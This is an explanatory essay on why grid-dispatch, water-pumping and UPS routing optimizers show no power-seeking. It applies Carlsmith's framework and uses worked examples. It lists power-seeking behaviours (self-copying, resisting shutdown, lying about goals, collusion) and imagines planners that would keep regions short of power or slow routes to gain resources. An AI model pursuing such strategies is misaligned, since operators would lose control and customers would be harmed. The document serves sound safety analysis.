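# Optimization planners that run grids, deliveries and schedules without seeking power

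## What an optimization planner is, and what seeking power would look like

An optimization planner is a computer program that searches over possible sequences of actions and returns the one that scores best on a stated objective, within stated limits. Grid operators use such programs to set the output of power stations, delivery companies use them to put their drivers' stops in order, and airlines use them to match crews with flights. The mathematics behind many of these programs matured during the Second World War. According to Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum's *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023), mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union were then looking for ways to plan wood production or allocate air forces on limited budgets. The best-known technique is still called linear programming, where "programming" originally meant drawing up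 a schedule rather than writing computer code.

These planners make long chains of decisions with large consequences, and people who worry about advanced AI treat planning towards a goal as a warning sign. Yet nobody has reported a grid program or a route program trying to gain resources that its designers had not given it, or trying to stop people from switching it off. Two newer kinds of software, pricing programs that learned to keep prices high and language-model agents put in charge of a business, come closer to being exceptions. The explanation for the older planners' clean record depends on what they compute and what would count as seeking power.

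### A pump, a tank and three hours

For example, a village has a water tank and an electric pump. The tank can hold 60 cubic metres and now contains 10. The pump can lift at most 20 cubic metres an hour, and electricity gets more expensive towards evening, when the village uses the most water. The table gives the forecast for the next three hours and the cheapest plan that keeps the village supplied.

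| Hour | Village uses (m³) | Cost of pumping (pence per m³) | Best plan: pump (m³) | Left in tank (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The three amounts to pump, x₁, x₂ and x₃, are the decision variables, the quantities the program may set. Together they form its action menu, the complete list of things it can choose, which the designers fixed when they wrote the problem down. The objective is the number the program makes as small as it can, here the electricity bill, x₁ + 2x₂ + 5x₃. The constraints are the limits. No x may go below 0 or above 20, and the tank may never run dry or overflow. Since the village will use 60 cubic metres and the tank starts with 10, the pump must lift at least 50. The cheapest way is to run the pump at full capacity for the two cheap hours and lift the remaining 10 in the expensive hour, which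 costs 110 pence.

The best plan leaves the tank empty. As Laufer and colleagues observe, optimal solutions tend to run right up to the limits that designers set. Suppose the managers would like 10 cubic metres left at the end for the fire brigade. They can make this a hard constraint, which every plan must meet, or a soft constraint, which a plan may break for a penalty added to its score. If the penalty is 3 pence per missing cubic metre, the program leaves the tank empty and takes the 30-pence penalty, because pumping the reserve in the third hour would cost 50 pence. If the penalty is 8 pence per cubic metre, it pumps the reserve. The program contains nothing about fires and only compares the cost of pumping with a penalty that a person chose.

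The planning horizon is how far ahead the program counts consequences. With a one-hour horizon, the cheapest plan is to pump nothing and drain the tank in hour 1, then pump just the 10 that the village needs in hour 2. In hour 3 the village needs 40, but the tank is empty and the pump can lift only 20, so the taps run dry. With a three-hour horizon, it becomes worth paying to pump water before anyone needs it.

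Forecasts are never quite right, so operators usually use rolling replanning, which means solving the problem again at short intervals with new data and carrying out only the first part of each plan. Suppose the village uses 14 cubic metres in the first hour instead of 10. The tank then holds 16 instead of the expected 20, and the old plan would leave the village 4 short in hour 3. The program therefore solves a new problem covering hours 2 to 4, and the new plan is to pump 14 in hour 3. An hour later, the program solves the problem again and replaces the rest of that plan.

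A pump that could lift 21 cubic metres an hour instead of 20 would shift some of the work into the cheaper hours and cut the bill from 110 pence to 103. Solvers for linear programs produce figures of this kind as a by-product. Economists call them shadow prices, and they measure what it would be worth to loosen each limit a little. The software therefore computes the value of a bigger pump but does nothing to get one, because buying pumps is not among its decision variables.

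Real planners differ from this one in size and in how they search. Linear programming handles problems in which every cost and limit is a straight-line relationship, and it finds a plan that is provably as good as any other. Mixed-integer programming can give the same guarantee when some variables must be whole numbers (a generator is on or off, a truck goes or stays), but the computing time can grow enormously, and operators often stop once the solver can show that their plan is within some small margin of the best. Heuristic search starts from a workable plan, tries changes such as swapping two stops on a route, and keeps those that improve the score, without proving how close the result is to the best. A learned policy is a rule, usually a neural network, trained by trial and error to pick actions that raise a cumulative reward, a process called reinforcement learning. Most of the searching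 happens during training, and in operation the policy may simply turn a situation into an action.

### Planning, strategic awareness and power

The vocabulary for describing power-seeking comes largely from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith is concerned with future AI systems that have three properties at once.

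A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. It does agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. It has strategic awareness if those models are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Joe Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness is whether the model could answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person could, and whether the system uses that same model when it plans.

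His examples show that a system can have some of these properties without the others. He counts MuZero, which learns for itself a model of chess, Go, shogi or Atari games and uses it to choose moves, as an agentic planner. He also counts the Go program AlphaGo and, as he understood them in 2021, various self-driving cars. AlphaGo and the cars lack strategic awareness, because AlphaGo models only the board and the cars combine route-finding with short-term predictions of what other road users will do. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not plan. He leaves open how to classify AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. A text-predicting system asked for an excellent business plan falls outside the definition if it merely writes the plan, since it does not choose its words to bring about a result it is pursuing.

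Carlsmith also distinguishes misaligned behaviour from power-seeking. He calls behaviour misaligned when designers did not intend it and it results from the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, but its objective may be fine. He gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but because of a fault in its objectives, it sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. People in town B might be badly hurt, but the system isn't trying to gain power, for example by hacking into extra computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or to keep the power it has, for example by resisting engineers who try to take it off the grid. Carlsmith considers it much less dangerous than a system that seeks power, because the people in charge can notice the fault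 and correct it without the system resisting.

The pump program can fail in the same way. If the managers wanted a reserve for the fire brigade but carelessly set the penalty at 3 pence, letting the tank run empty is misaligned behaviour in Carlsmith's sense, and a house could burn down as a result. The managers need only raise the penalty to fix it.

Power-seeking, then, means active efforts by a system to gain or keep influence, resources or freedom from shutdown in ways its designers did not intend. Carlsmith gives a long list of what this might look like in practice. A system might try to:

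- break out of a contained environment, hack, or copy itself as a backup;
- get hold of money, computing resources, or information and channels of influence that nobody authorised;
- lie about its goals, or resist monitoring, retraining and shutdown;
- build new AI systems, or collude with existing ones;
- impersonate people, get people to do things for it, or increase human reliance on it;
- manipulate politics, weaken institutions, seize factories or laboratories, or harm people directly.

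Most of these signs would be hard to mistake for ordinary operation. Human reliance is harder to judge, because people come to depend heavily on any planner that works. A company that has planned by software for twenty years may no longer employ anyone who could do the job by hand, but that dependence grew out of the company's own choices. Reliance would be a sign of power-seeking only if the software chose actions because they deepened the dependence, and its designers had not intended this. The same goes for getting people to do things. A driver who follows a computed route is using the program as the company intended.

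The list is based on the idea of an instrumental goal, something worth having only because it helps to reach another goal. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, names survival, unchanged objectives, better thinking, better technology and more resources as instrumental goals that would serve a very wide range of final goals. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's original statement of the idea treats two claims as one. The first is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goals, whatever they are, and the second is that many agents would therefore pursue those things. Thorstad says he has plenty of uses for money, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and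 the law.

The pump shows the same gap between what would help and what the program pursues, but for a different reason. A bigger pump would improve the result by 7 pence, but the program doesn't pursue one because it has no variable for it. Thorstad adds that power-seeking comes in degrees. Wanting a monthly salary is far from wanting to rule the world, and an argument for catastrophe has to establish something close to the latter. Ordinary planners have no record of seeking power even on a small scale, so we also need to explain why a scheduling program, for example, doesn't take a little extra computer time.

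### Does dispatch software plan at all, in this sense?

A program that plans routes or schedules generators can be an agentic planner under Carlsmith's definition, even though its goal is narrow, it starts and stops on command, and it can do only one sort of thing. The definition requires a model that links actions to outcomes, and a process that uses the model to select actions whose outcomes score well. Carlsmith says explicitly that agentic planning need not be open-ended, that the objectives need not be long-term, and that the system need not have any particular set of opportunities for action. A system that can only answer questions may qualify, as may one that plans only when given a task. The pump program meets the requirements with a few lines of algebra.

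The word "execute" is harder to apply. A route program only hands a list of stops to a driver, and Carlsmith notes that generating a plan is not the same as agentic planning. But his example, a system that writes business plans, is excluded because it does not choose its output for the sake of a result. A route program returns one order of stops rather than another because that order scores better, so its output serves its objective even if a person does the driving. Carlsmith also expects agentic planning to be useful in systems that only produce ideas or designs for people to accept or reject. He adds in a footnote that if the human share of a task does not really constrain what the whole system does, it may not matter whether a human or a machine performs it. The difficulty does not arise when a grid program sends its instructions straight to the generators.

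An optimization planner also has a thin model of the world, so it may not count as planning in Carlsmith's sense. His paradigm is human planning, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, and he treats likeness to that as a matter of degree. A handful of inequalities that an engineer typed in is not very like it. But he counts self-driving cars as planners, while describing their long-range planning as similar to Google Maps and based on a fairly impoverished model of the world. A delivery planner is similar, so I think the comparison settles the question well enough.

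So routing and dispatch software is only weakly an agentic planner, and it has no strategic awareness. Whether it has advanced capability is harder to say. It computes dispatches better than any person, but that is not obviously a task that confers power, and Carlsmith admits that his threshold is imprecise. He also concedes that weak enough versions of these concepts may not support his prediction that a system will seek power when doing so would serve a faulty objective and its models let it recognise this. If routing programs did not count as planners, the fact that they don't seek power would not be evidence about whether planning is a warning sign.

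In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith tightened the conditions. The system must be able to search over plans, choose among them and execute them, and planning must actually drive its behaviour. It must also stick to its plans well enough to carry them out. Rolling replanning meets this condition because the program replaces each plan in pursuit of the same objective, whereas Carlsmith has in mind a system that drops a plan to pursue some other priority. But ordinary planners clearly fail another condition, that the search include at least one plan that involves going rogue, his term for seeking power in problematic and unintended ways. The pump program ranks every combination of three volumes of water, and none of them involves seeking power.

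### Three explanations and four questions

Three things may explain why these planners have no record of seeking power, and Carlsmith discusses an idea similar to each as a way of keeping much more capable systems safe.

Bounded objectives are the most familiar reason a planner might not seek power. A planner that counts costs over only the next hour or day has little use for power that takes a month to acquire. Carlsmith (2025) gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes, where extra computing power might help in principle but there is no time to steal it. If short horizons are what has kept planners harmless, the risk should grow as horizons lengthen. Carlsmith adds that whether a deadline is short depends on how much the system can do before it.

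Another possible reason these planners don't seek power is that their menu of actions is fixed. Laufer and colleagues stress that choosing the decision variables means deciding in advance what the decision-maker controls and treating everything else as given. Carlsmith's everyday parallel is paying a contractor for work without giving him access to the company bank account. If this explanation is right, the range of actions on the menu matters more than how far ahead the planner looks. A planner that looks only one day ahead could still be a worry if it could spend money freely or write and run code. A fixed menu protects only as long as the planner can't act outside it, just as withholding access to the bank account fails if the contractor is good enough at hacking to get in anyway.

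Another possible explanation is human execution, meaning that people approve the plan or carry it out. A driver can ignore a foolish route, and a controller can refuse a schedule. Carlsmith thinks people who do some of the sub-tasks may well provide a useful check, but he expects pressure to remove them as machines get faster and people slow the process down. If human execution explains the record, planners under direct control, whose output goes to machines with no person approving each step, should behave worse than the rest.

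The planners may also lack any representation of power, as the pump does. Carlsmith imagines a more sophisticated version of his grid system that understands what seizing resources would achieve and still favours town A, but never considers seizing them. He thinks this is possible and that training might produce it, but he calls it "a delicate dance" because the system would have to keep ignoring something that its own model shows to be useful. An ordinary dispatch program avoids this difficulty because its model doesn't include what seizing resources would achieve.

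Most real planners combine these features, so a single case is seldom enough to tell the explanations apart. We can do so by comparing cases, provided we ask the same four questions about each: what the planner optimizes and how far ahead, what it can choose, who carries out the plan, and what its model contains.

For the pump, the first two answers are the cost in pence over three hours and three volumes between 0 and 20. The third answer, whether the plan goes to a caretaker or straight to the motor, doesn't change the algebra. The model contains a tank level, a forecast of water use and a list of prices. It doesn't include a caretaker or an off-switch, so the program can't score a plan to keep itself running.

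## Power-grid dispatch: a new plan every five minutes

Power lines can't store electricity the way the village pump's tank stored water, so whoever runs a grid has to keep production equal to consumption from one second to the next. In much of the United States, a regional operator that owns neither power stations nor lines does this. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for more than 27 million customers, and PJM runs it in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. Companies tell the operator what their stations can produce and at what price, and the operator's software chooses among the offers.

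The software solves two planning problems. Unit commitment, usually solved a day ahead, determines which stations to switch on. Economic dispatch, solved about every five minutes, determines how much each running station should produce.

### Which stations to start

Suppose two power stations supply one town. Station A produces electricity for 20 dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh) and can supply up to 80 megawatts (MW). Station B costs 50 dollars per MWh and can supply up to 60 MW. One megawatt supplies about 250 Texas homes in peak hours, according to Drake (2026), *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*.

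Suppose B also costs 1,000 dollars to start and cannot run below 10 MW, and the town needs 100 MW in the first hour, 75 in the second and 100 in the third. A could supply the second hour alone for 1,500 dollars. Keeping B on at its minimum raises that hour's cost to 1,800 dollars, because 10 MW from B replace cheaper power from A. The cheapest plan still keeps B running, because restarting it for the third hour would cost 1,000 dollars, but a program that planned one hour at a time would switch it off.

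A real unit commitment problem is a mixed-integer program with an on-off variable for every generator in every hour. *System and Market Operations Tutorial* (Ela, Chen and Gillain, 2025) gives the objective as production cost plus a penalty for every limit the plan breaks. The limits include how long a generator must stay on or off once it has switched, how often it may start in a day, and how much charge a battery has left from earlier hours. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has about 1,400 generators. One on-off choice per generator per hour makes 33,600 choices a day, and many of them restrict what the same generator can do later.

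The full name is security-constrained unit commitment, where "security" means the grid must survive a breakdown. A national reliability rule requires flows to stay within limits after the loss of any one line or generator. A large operator has too many lines and possible failures to include them all in the problem. According to Ela and colleagues, the solver starts with a list of perhaps 7,000 line limits and produces a plan. A separate program then tests the plan on a detailed model of the network (MISO's has 45,000 connection points). It adds any limit the plan would violate, and the solver runs again.

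The operator then runs another commitment round using its own forecasts of demand and wind, in case the companies' bids leave too few stations running. ERCOT calls the resulting orders reliability unit commitments.

### How much each station should produce

Economic dispatch takes the running stations as given and sets their output. Hong Chen, in *Security Constrained Economic Dispatch (SCED) Overview*, writes out the problem in full. Leaving aside customers who buy only below a certain price, the program has to

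minimise Σ (cᵢPᵢ + oᵢRᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the output of station i and cᵢ is the price its owner asks per MWh. Rᵢ is the capacity the station holds back as a reserve for emergencies, and oᵢ is the price its owner asks for holding it. The plan has to respect these limits:

| Limit | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Power balance | ΣPᵢ = demand + losses | Production matches consumption, plus what the lines lose as heat |
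| Output | Pᵢ ≥ minimumᵢ and Pᵢ + Rᵢ ≤ maximumᵢ | A station cannot sell the same megawatt as both energy and reserve |
| Ramp | Pᵢ within rampᵢ × T of its present level | A station can move only so far in T minutes |
| Lines | flowₖ ≤ limitₖ for each line k | No overload, either now or after any single failure |
| Reserves | ΣRᵢ ≥ requirement | Enough spare capacity across the grid |

The flow on a line depends on every station's output, and the exact relationship is nonlinear. Engineers approximate it with a weighted sum of the stations' outputs, where each weight is the share of an extra megawatt from that station that would travel along that line. Dispatch is then a linear program like the pump's, and a solver can solve it for a whole region in a minute or two.

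In the town, both stations are now running and demand is 100 MW. If we ignore B's minimum output and start-up cost, the cheapest dispatch is 80 MW from A and 20 MW from B, which costs $1,600 + $1,000 = $2,600 an hour.

Now suppose two lines connect A to the town, and each can carry 60 MW. Normally they share A's 80 MW, but if one failed, the other would have to carry all of it, so the security rule limits A to 60 MW in advance. B supplies the other 40 MW, and the cost rises to 1,200 + 2,000 = 3,200 dollars an hour. The town pays an extra 600 dollars an hour to protect against a line failure, which on most days doesn't happen.

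Ramp limits can also make a grid use an expensive station when a cheaper one has spare capacity. In one of Chen's examples, demand rises by 50 MW in ten minutes. The cheapest station is already at full output, and the next cheapest can increase its output by only 4 MW a minute, so it adds 40 MW and a more expensive station adds the other 10. If demand then holds steady, the cheaper of these two stations takes over that 10 MW in the next ten minutes and the more expensive one reduces its output.

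Raising the limit on A's lines by 1 MW would save 30 dollars an hour, which is the limit's shadow price. The pump program's shadow prices stayed inside the computer, but a grid operator uses shadow prices to set what people pay and receive for power. In the example, power is worth 50 dollars per MWh in the town and 20 dollars at A, and the 30-dollar gap is the shadow price of the line limit.

Many of the limits are soft, and the penalties for breaking them also affect prices. The *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), by PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes 11.1 per cent of PJM's average real-time price in 2025 to penalties on line limits. People choose these penalties and argue about them. ERCOT's committees are reviewing the cap on its line penalties and the curves that set what a shortage of reserves costs.

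### From the solver to the turbine

In Texas, dispatch instructions pass from the solver to the power stations almost entirely automatically. ERCOT's *Real-Time Market Operations* (2026), a training course for companies in the market, describes the process. Every few seconds, the companies send ERCOT the current limits of their stations. Before each dispatch run, a separate program checks the network against possible failures and passes on the line limits that matter. The solver then returns a base point for each station (the output it should move to over the next five minutes), any reserve the station must hold, and the prices. ERCOT transmits these over a data link to the companies that represent the stations, and the course describes no step at which a person approves them.

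Demand changes between the five-minute plans, so another program, load frequency control, runs every four seconds. American grids run at 60 hertz, and the frequency falls when consumption exceeds production. The program corrects this by adjusting the output of stations that have sold a service called regulation, each in proportion to the amount it sold, regardless of price. It sends each station an updated set point that combines the move towards the base point with any regulation. ERCOT can charge a generating company whose output differs from the set point by more than 5 per cent or 5 MW, whichever is greater. In one of the course's exercises, a station with a set point of 50 MW produces 57. The company pays if the frequency is 60.02 hertz but not if it is 59.94, because the extra power then helps bring the frequency back up.

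Below that layer, equipment reacts by itself. Some generators raise their output once the frequency falls to 59.983 hertz. Within half a second of it falling to 59.70 hertz, relays disconnect customers who are paid to accept this. Among the reserves the course covers, only stations that are switched off need an instruction from a person.

At PJM, a dispatcher reviews the solver's plan before orders go to the power stations. *RTSCED and 5 Minute Dispatch* (Shah 2024) describes a rolling replanning cycle in which the software solves five versions of the problem every five minutes. Solving takes about a minute and a half, and the dispatcher's review takes about two minutes. Each plan is for ten minutes ahead. New orders go out before the stations have completed their previous ones, so the solver assumes that each station will spend the first five minutes finishing its previous order. For example,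 a station that is producing 60 MW, has orders to reach 70, and can move 2 MW a minute should be at 70 in five minutes. The solver therefore starts from 70 and can order up to 80.

### What dispatchers approve, adjust and override

PJM's dispatchers judge a plan largely by experience. *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (Baizman, 2019) describes how they check whether the outputs make sense, look for unusually high or low values, see whether the right stations are moving, and treat a strange price as a possible sign of bad input data. Once they approve a case, the signals reach the generators as fast as telecommunications allow.

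The market monitor's most detailed published counts of these decisions are from 2018 and early 2019, when the software solved three versions every three minutes. *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (Josyula, 2019) reports that dispatchers approved 62,252 of 242,076 solved cases, about a quarter, in the first five months of 2019. The three versions in each run differed only in how much demand they assumed, and the dispatcher needed just one, so this approval rate does not mean that dispatchers rejected three quarters of the software's advice.

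Dispatchers also change the solver's inputs. They can raise or lower the demand forecast, an adjustment called load bias. In 2018 the average bias across all cases was −582 MW and the median was −500 MW, both under 1 per cent of PJM's average load. Only 11.3 per cent of cases had no bias, but that figure exaggerates how often dispatchers disagreed with the forecast, because the three cases in each run had to have different biases. Dispatchers can also alter how much of a line's limit the solver may use. During a shift, they can change the solver's objective by overriding the cap on the cost of respecting that limit.

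Dispatchers' choices matter most when reserves run short. A plan that misses the reserve requirement can trigger shortage pricing, which raises prices across the market. In early 2019, dispatchers approved 28 of the 2,341 cases that showed a shortage, about 1.2 per cent, compared with a quarter of all cases. The pattern seems to have continued. In 2025, Monitoring Analytics counted 5,496 five-minute intervals (5.2 per cent of the year) in which at least one version showed a shortage, and 147 in which PJM triggered shortage pricing. Many of the other shortages may have come from versions that assumed too much demand, since more than one version showed a shortage in only 1,824 intervals. Dispatchers may also have preferred plans without a shortage. The counts can't separate these two effects, but they show that dispatchers have considerable influence over the price of electricity.

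Sometimes dispatchers bypass the solver. Shah describes a solar park that is producing 50 MW, though its owner's data gives a maximum of 100. More power from the park would relieve an overloaded line, so the solver orders the park up to 100 MW and treats the overload as resolved. The extra 50 MW never arrives and the line stays overloaded, so the dispatcher has to order another station to change its output.

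Neither operator seems to publish a complete count of such interventions, but two measures give an idea of their scale. PJM makes uplift payments to power stations that ran to support the grid but did not recover their costs from market prices. These payments rose from 34 cents per MWh of load in 2024 to 94 cents in 2025, when they totaled roughly 760 million dollars. Not all uplift results from dispatchers' decisions, but PJM (2025) said that high uplift often points to operating actions that market prices fail to cover. Texas's operator, ERCOT, has been issuing fewer reliability unit commitments. Collins (2026) reported in *Commercial Markets Update* that ERCOT issued none in February 2026, the first month without one in more than two years.

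### Giving the solver a new choice

Until recently, ERCOT's five-minute solver could not assign reserves to power stations. It took those assignments from the previous day's market and optimized energy output around them.

The two-station example shows why this was wasteful. Suppose the line has no limit and the town needs 30 MW of reserve. The day before, ERCOT expects demand of 50 MW, so it plans for A to produce 50 and hold its other 30 MW in reserve. Demand turns out to be 100. With the reserve fixed at A, A can produce only 50 and B must produce the other 50, which costs 3,500 dollars an hour. If the solver can also move reserves, and B can add at most 20 MW quickly enough to count as reserve, it puts 20 MW of the reserve on B and leaves 10 on A. A then produces 70 and B produces 30, and the cost falls to 2,900 dollars an hour.

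ERCOT began optimizing energy and reserves together in its real-time market on 5 December 2025, which allowed its solver to move reserves. The change followed eight years of studies, committees and software trials. ERCOT's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B)* (2025) recounts that the Texas utility regulator ordered a study of the idea in 2017 and that the market monitor published its evaluation in June 2018. PJM was already optimizing energy and most of its reserves together every five minutes in 2019.

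ERCOT (2026) projects savings of more than a billion dollars a year and fewer manual actions by its operators. There is less measured evidence. Collins reports that fewer line limits constrained the dispatch in December and January than in November, and Drake shows that the solver often moved reserves to different stations from those chosen the day before. According to Yes Energy's *6 Months in Review*, which excludes a January storm from the comparison, average day-ahead prices fell for every type of reserve except one. Before-and-after comparisons cannot rule out the weather as a cause, and February was mild. ERCOT's staff also had to adjust the software after the launch, including by tightening the margin within which the solver may stop short of a proven optimum.

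The Western Energy Imbalance Market, in which grid operators across the western United States trade electricity in real time, has a longer record of savings. It produced 1.62 billion dollars of benefits in 2025, bringing the total since 2014 to 8.24 billion, according to California ISO's *Western Energy Imbalance Market Surpasses $8 Billion in Total Benefits Since Inception* (2026). California ISO runs the market and calculated the figures, which depend on estimates of what its members would have spent without it. The savings come from sharing power stations over a wide area as well as from good software.

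### When the software or its data is wrong

From 1 October until 23 October 2025, PJM's software for choosing which stations provide regulation wrongly treated the ramping ability that a station used for regulation in one half-hour as unavailable in the next. Coal and gas stations therefore often dropped out after a single half-hour, although nothing was wrong with them. With fewer suppliers left, prices rose. The error ended with a fix to the software, as Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitoring Report* (2026) describes.

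PJM's program had a sensible objective but a wrong assumption about ramping, so it was closer to Carlsmith's incompetent trading program than to his imaginary grid AI, which has a faulty objective and favours town A. The error moved money from customers to generating companies for three weeks, but the program did nothing to keep it in place.

ERCOT had two data failures in February 2026 that were harder to correct. In the first week, its day-ahead software calculated some transmission limits from an outdated model of the network. Throughout the month, its real-time software used old fuel costs to calculate price caps for a few stations. (The real-time solver uses companies' offers as submitted, including any from bidding programs that push prices up, so ERCOT runs it twice per cycle and caps some offers in the second run.) Collins reports that staff could not reconstruct the correct limits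 and caps to recalculate the prices, so ERCOT left the wrong prices in place.

If the solver returned no plan, the power should stay on at first. Load frequency control, a separate program, would keep correcting the frequency from the last base points, and generators would still respond automatically to a sudden drop in frequency. But the regulation reserve is limited, and as demand moved away from the last plan, the reserve would run out unless dispatchers themselves ordered power stations to raise or lower their output. PJM's dispatchers already give such orders when the solver's plan doesn't work, and they can rerun the solver on demand.

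### The four questions

The commitment program minimises production cost and penalties over a day, and PJM's dispatch program does so for a point ten minutes ahead. This short horizon helps keep the dispatch program from seeking more resources. Dispatch sets prices, and high prices in one place encourage companies to build power stations there. A planner with a ten-year horizon and a model of investors might keep a region short of electricity so that companies would build more stations for it to use. It could do this by choosing from the same megawatt outputs as the real program. The real program compares costs only a few minutes ahead, and its equations don't include investors.

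The software can choose whether each station is on or off, its output and its reserves, within limits that the stations' owners submit. PJM's software cannot choose to cut off a neighbourhood in an emergency. Dispatchers order that, in what PJM calls a manual load dump, and the software receives the order as an input. People have to add any new choice to the software, as the eight years in Texas show.

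A PJM dispatcher approves each plan. ERCOT sends its base points straight to the generating companies' systems, and its frequency control acts every four seconds, too fast for anyone to approve each action. Neither operator's software has shown power-seeking behavior, so a person's approval of each plan can't be the main reason for its absence. But ERCOT's operators can still step in, so its record doesn't show what the software would do without human oversight.

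The model contains offers, limits, line weights and a demand forecast. It counts the electricity used by the solver's own computers in the same total as that used by street lamps. Monitoring Analytics complains that upgrades to PJM's commitment and dispatch software are years late and have no firm date. The model does not represent the software itself, so the solver cannot score a plan by whether it would bring the upgrades closer.

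## Delivery routes at UPS: a plan that drivers carry out

At the American parcel company UPS, software puts each van's deliveries in order and a person drives the route, whereas grid dispatch ends with machines changing their output. The software is called ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation). Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017) give the most detailed public account in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*. They helped build the system at UPS, so their figures for its results are the company's own.

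A typical UPS driver in the United States makes 140 to 160 stops a day. Even with 120 stops, the number of possible orders far exceeds the Earth's age in nanoseconds, according to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* (2016). Local planners use older software to decide which packages go into which van. The routing program, ORION, then chooses only the order of each van's stops.

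### What ORION minimises

Holland and colleagues write out the problem in an appendix. In simplified notation, the program has to

minimise Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ + Σ wWᵢ + Σ lᵢLᵢ + Σ (eᵢEᵢ + fᵢFᵢ)

The first sum is the cost of travel. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if the driver goes straight from stop i to stop j and 0 otherwise, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of serving i and driving on to j, including the driver's time and the mileage. Wᵢ is how long the driver waits at stop i until the customer can take the delivery, and Lᵢ is how late the driver is. Eᵢ and Fᵢ count how many places stop i falls before or after its usual range in the day's order. The remaining lowercase letters are the costs per unit of waiting, lateness or displacement.

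The usual range comes from a UPS practice that dates from the 1970s. Engineers drew a "base route" through each small area, a continuous path covering every street, and tried to put businesses early in the day. Drivers roughly followed it and loaders packed the vans to match. A customer might be the third stop one day and the tenth another, depending on who else has a package, so UPS used past deliveries to work out the earliest and latest position for each customer. Holland and colleagues call these limits consistency constraints. These limits and the delivery deadlines are soft, but the program must visit every stop exactly once and can't serve a customer before the agreed time.

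Suppose ORION is comparing the usual order of stops with a shortcut. Waiting costs 50 cents a minute, lateness costs 1 dollar a minute, and each position a customer falls outside their usual range in the order costs 40 cents.

| Cost | Usual order | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Travel and service | $410 | $398 |
| Waiting | $0 | 4 minutes, $2 |
| Lateness | $0 | 5 minutes, $5 |
| Position in the order | $0 | 20 places, $8 |
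| Total | $410 | $413 |

The program keeps the usual order. If UPS cut the price of displacement to 20 cents a place, the shortcut would cost 409 dollars and the program would choose it. As with the pump's fire reserve, a person sets the price that the program uses to compare routes.

An exact solver could in principle find the best order of stops, but UPS's tests showed it would take too long. The complete list of stops isn't known until the van is full, and the driver leaves immediately afterwards. One unproductive minute per driver per day would cost UPS about 15 million dollars a year.

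ORION therefore uses heuristic search. It combines several published methods, which UPS has adapted and whose details it keeps secret. One method cuts a few links in a route and rejoins the pieces differently. Another removes a batch of stops and reinserts them in better places. A third, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a worse route so that the search doesn't get stuck on a route that no small change would improve. Dataversity's *Predictive Analytics Route Planning Algorithm at UPS Followed a Long Path* (2016) reports that the calculation takes about eight seconds per route. ORION looks at only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, more than 200,000 according to Drexel LeBow, a business school.

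### Routes that drivers could not use

The first version of the program looked for the cheapest order that met the delivery times, without considering where each stop usually came in the route. To test it, the team loaded the stops from a real route onto a tablet computer, had the software order them, and drove the resulting route by car. After several months they concluded that drivers couldn't use the routes. UPS stopped the tests, and the team had 12 months to prove the idea or close the project.

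The order of deliveries changed from day to day, so drivers lost helpful habits such as avoiding a school at dismissal time. The program did not account for how loaders had packed the van, so drivers would have to hunt for packages. It also scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting packages from them. Some of the trouble came from bad data, such as maps that put customers in the wrong place.

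The bad maps count as incompetence in Carlsmith's sense, but the late business deliveries fit his definition of misaligned behaviour. The program did well on its stated objective, but that objective left out something UPS cared about. People could easily discover the omission by driving the route.

The team found it harder to say what was missing. UPS had been delivering packages for about a century but had few written rules for what made a route good. The team chose a single route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, corrected its map and built routes by hand for several days' worth of deliveries. Engineers from different departments argued over what consistency meant and for a while made no progress. Eventually they settled on the base route and turned it into the position limits.

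They also dealt with left turns and zigzagging across busy streets, which raise the risk of accidents. They added a penalty to the cost of travelling between two stops when the driver would have to do either, but ORION does not model the accidents themselves. It can still choose a left turn if the saving is large enough.

In October 2007, after about ten months of this work, the team took UPS's vice president of industrial engineering on a demonstration ride. Midway through, he asked whether UPS had been telling its drivers to do the wrong thing for years and rewarding them for it.

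The software did not add any of the new terms. It ranks routes by the costs it is given, so more computing time would only have produced lower-cost versions of the same unusable routes. This is a limitation for UPS, but it also means the program's criteria for a good route change only when a person edits them.

### A fresh start every minute

Loading takes about four hours each morning. Once a minute, ORION checks which packages are in each van and works out a complete route from scratch. It may produce about 240 routes for a van before the van leaves, and the driver uses only the last. UPS does this so that planners always have a current estimate of how long each driver's day will be and can move packages out of a van that has too much work.

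PJM's dispatch software carries a little information from one run to the next, because it assumes that power stations will finish carrying out their previous orders. ORION keeps no earlier plan that a change could disrupt, so when a planner takes ten packages out of a van, the next route leaves out those stops.

I don't think this explains ORION's record by itself, because a program can make a new plan every minute and still pursue the same objective. Suppose ORION minimised the cost of a van over a whole month, and its model included the planners who use its time estimates. Slow routes in the first week might lead the planners to give that van fewer packages, which would make it cheaper to run. A program that started from scratch each minute would find this strategy again each time, without remembering it.

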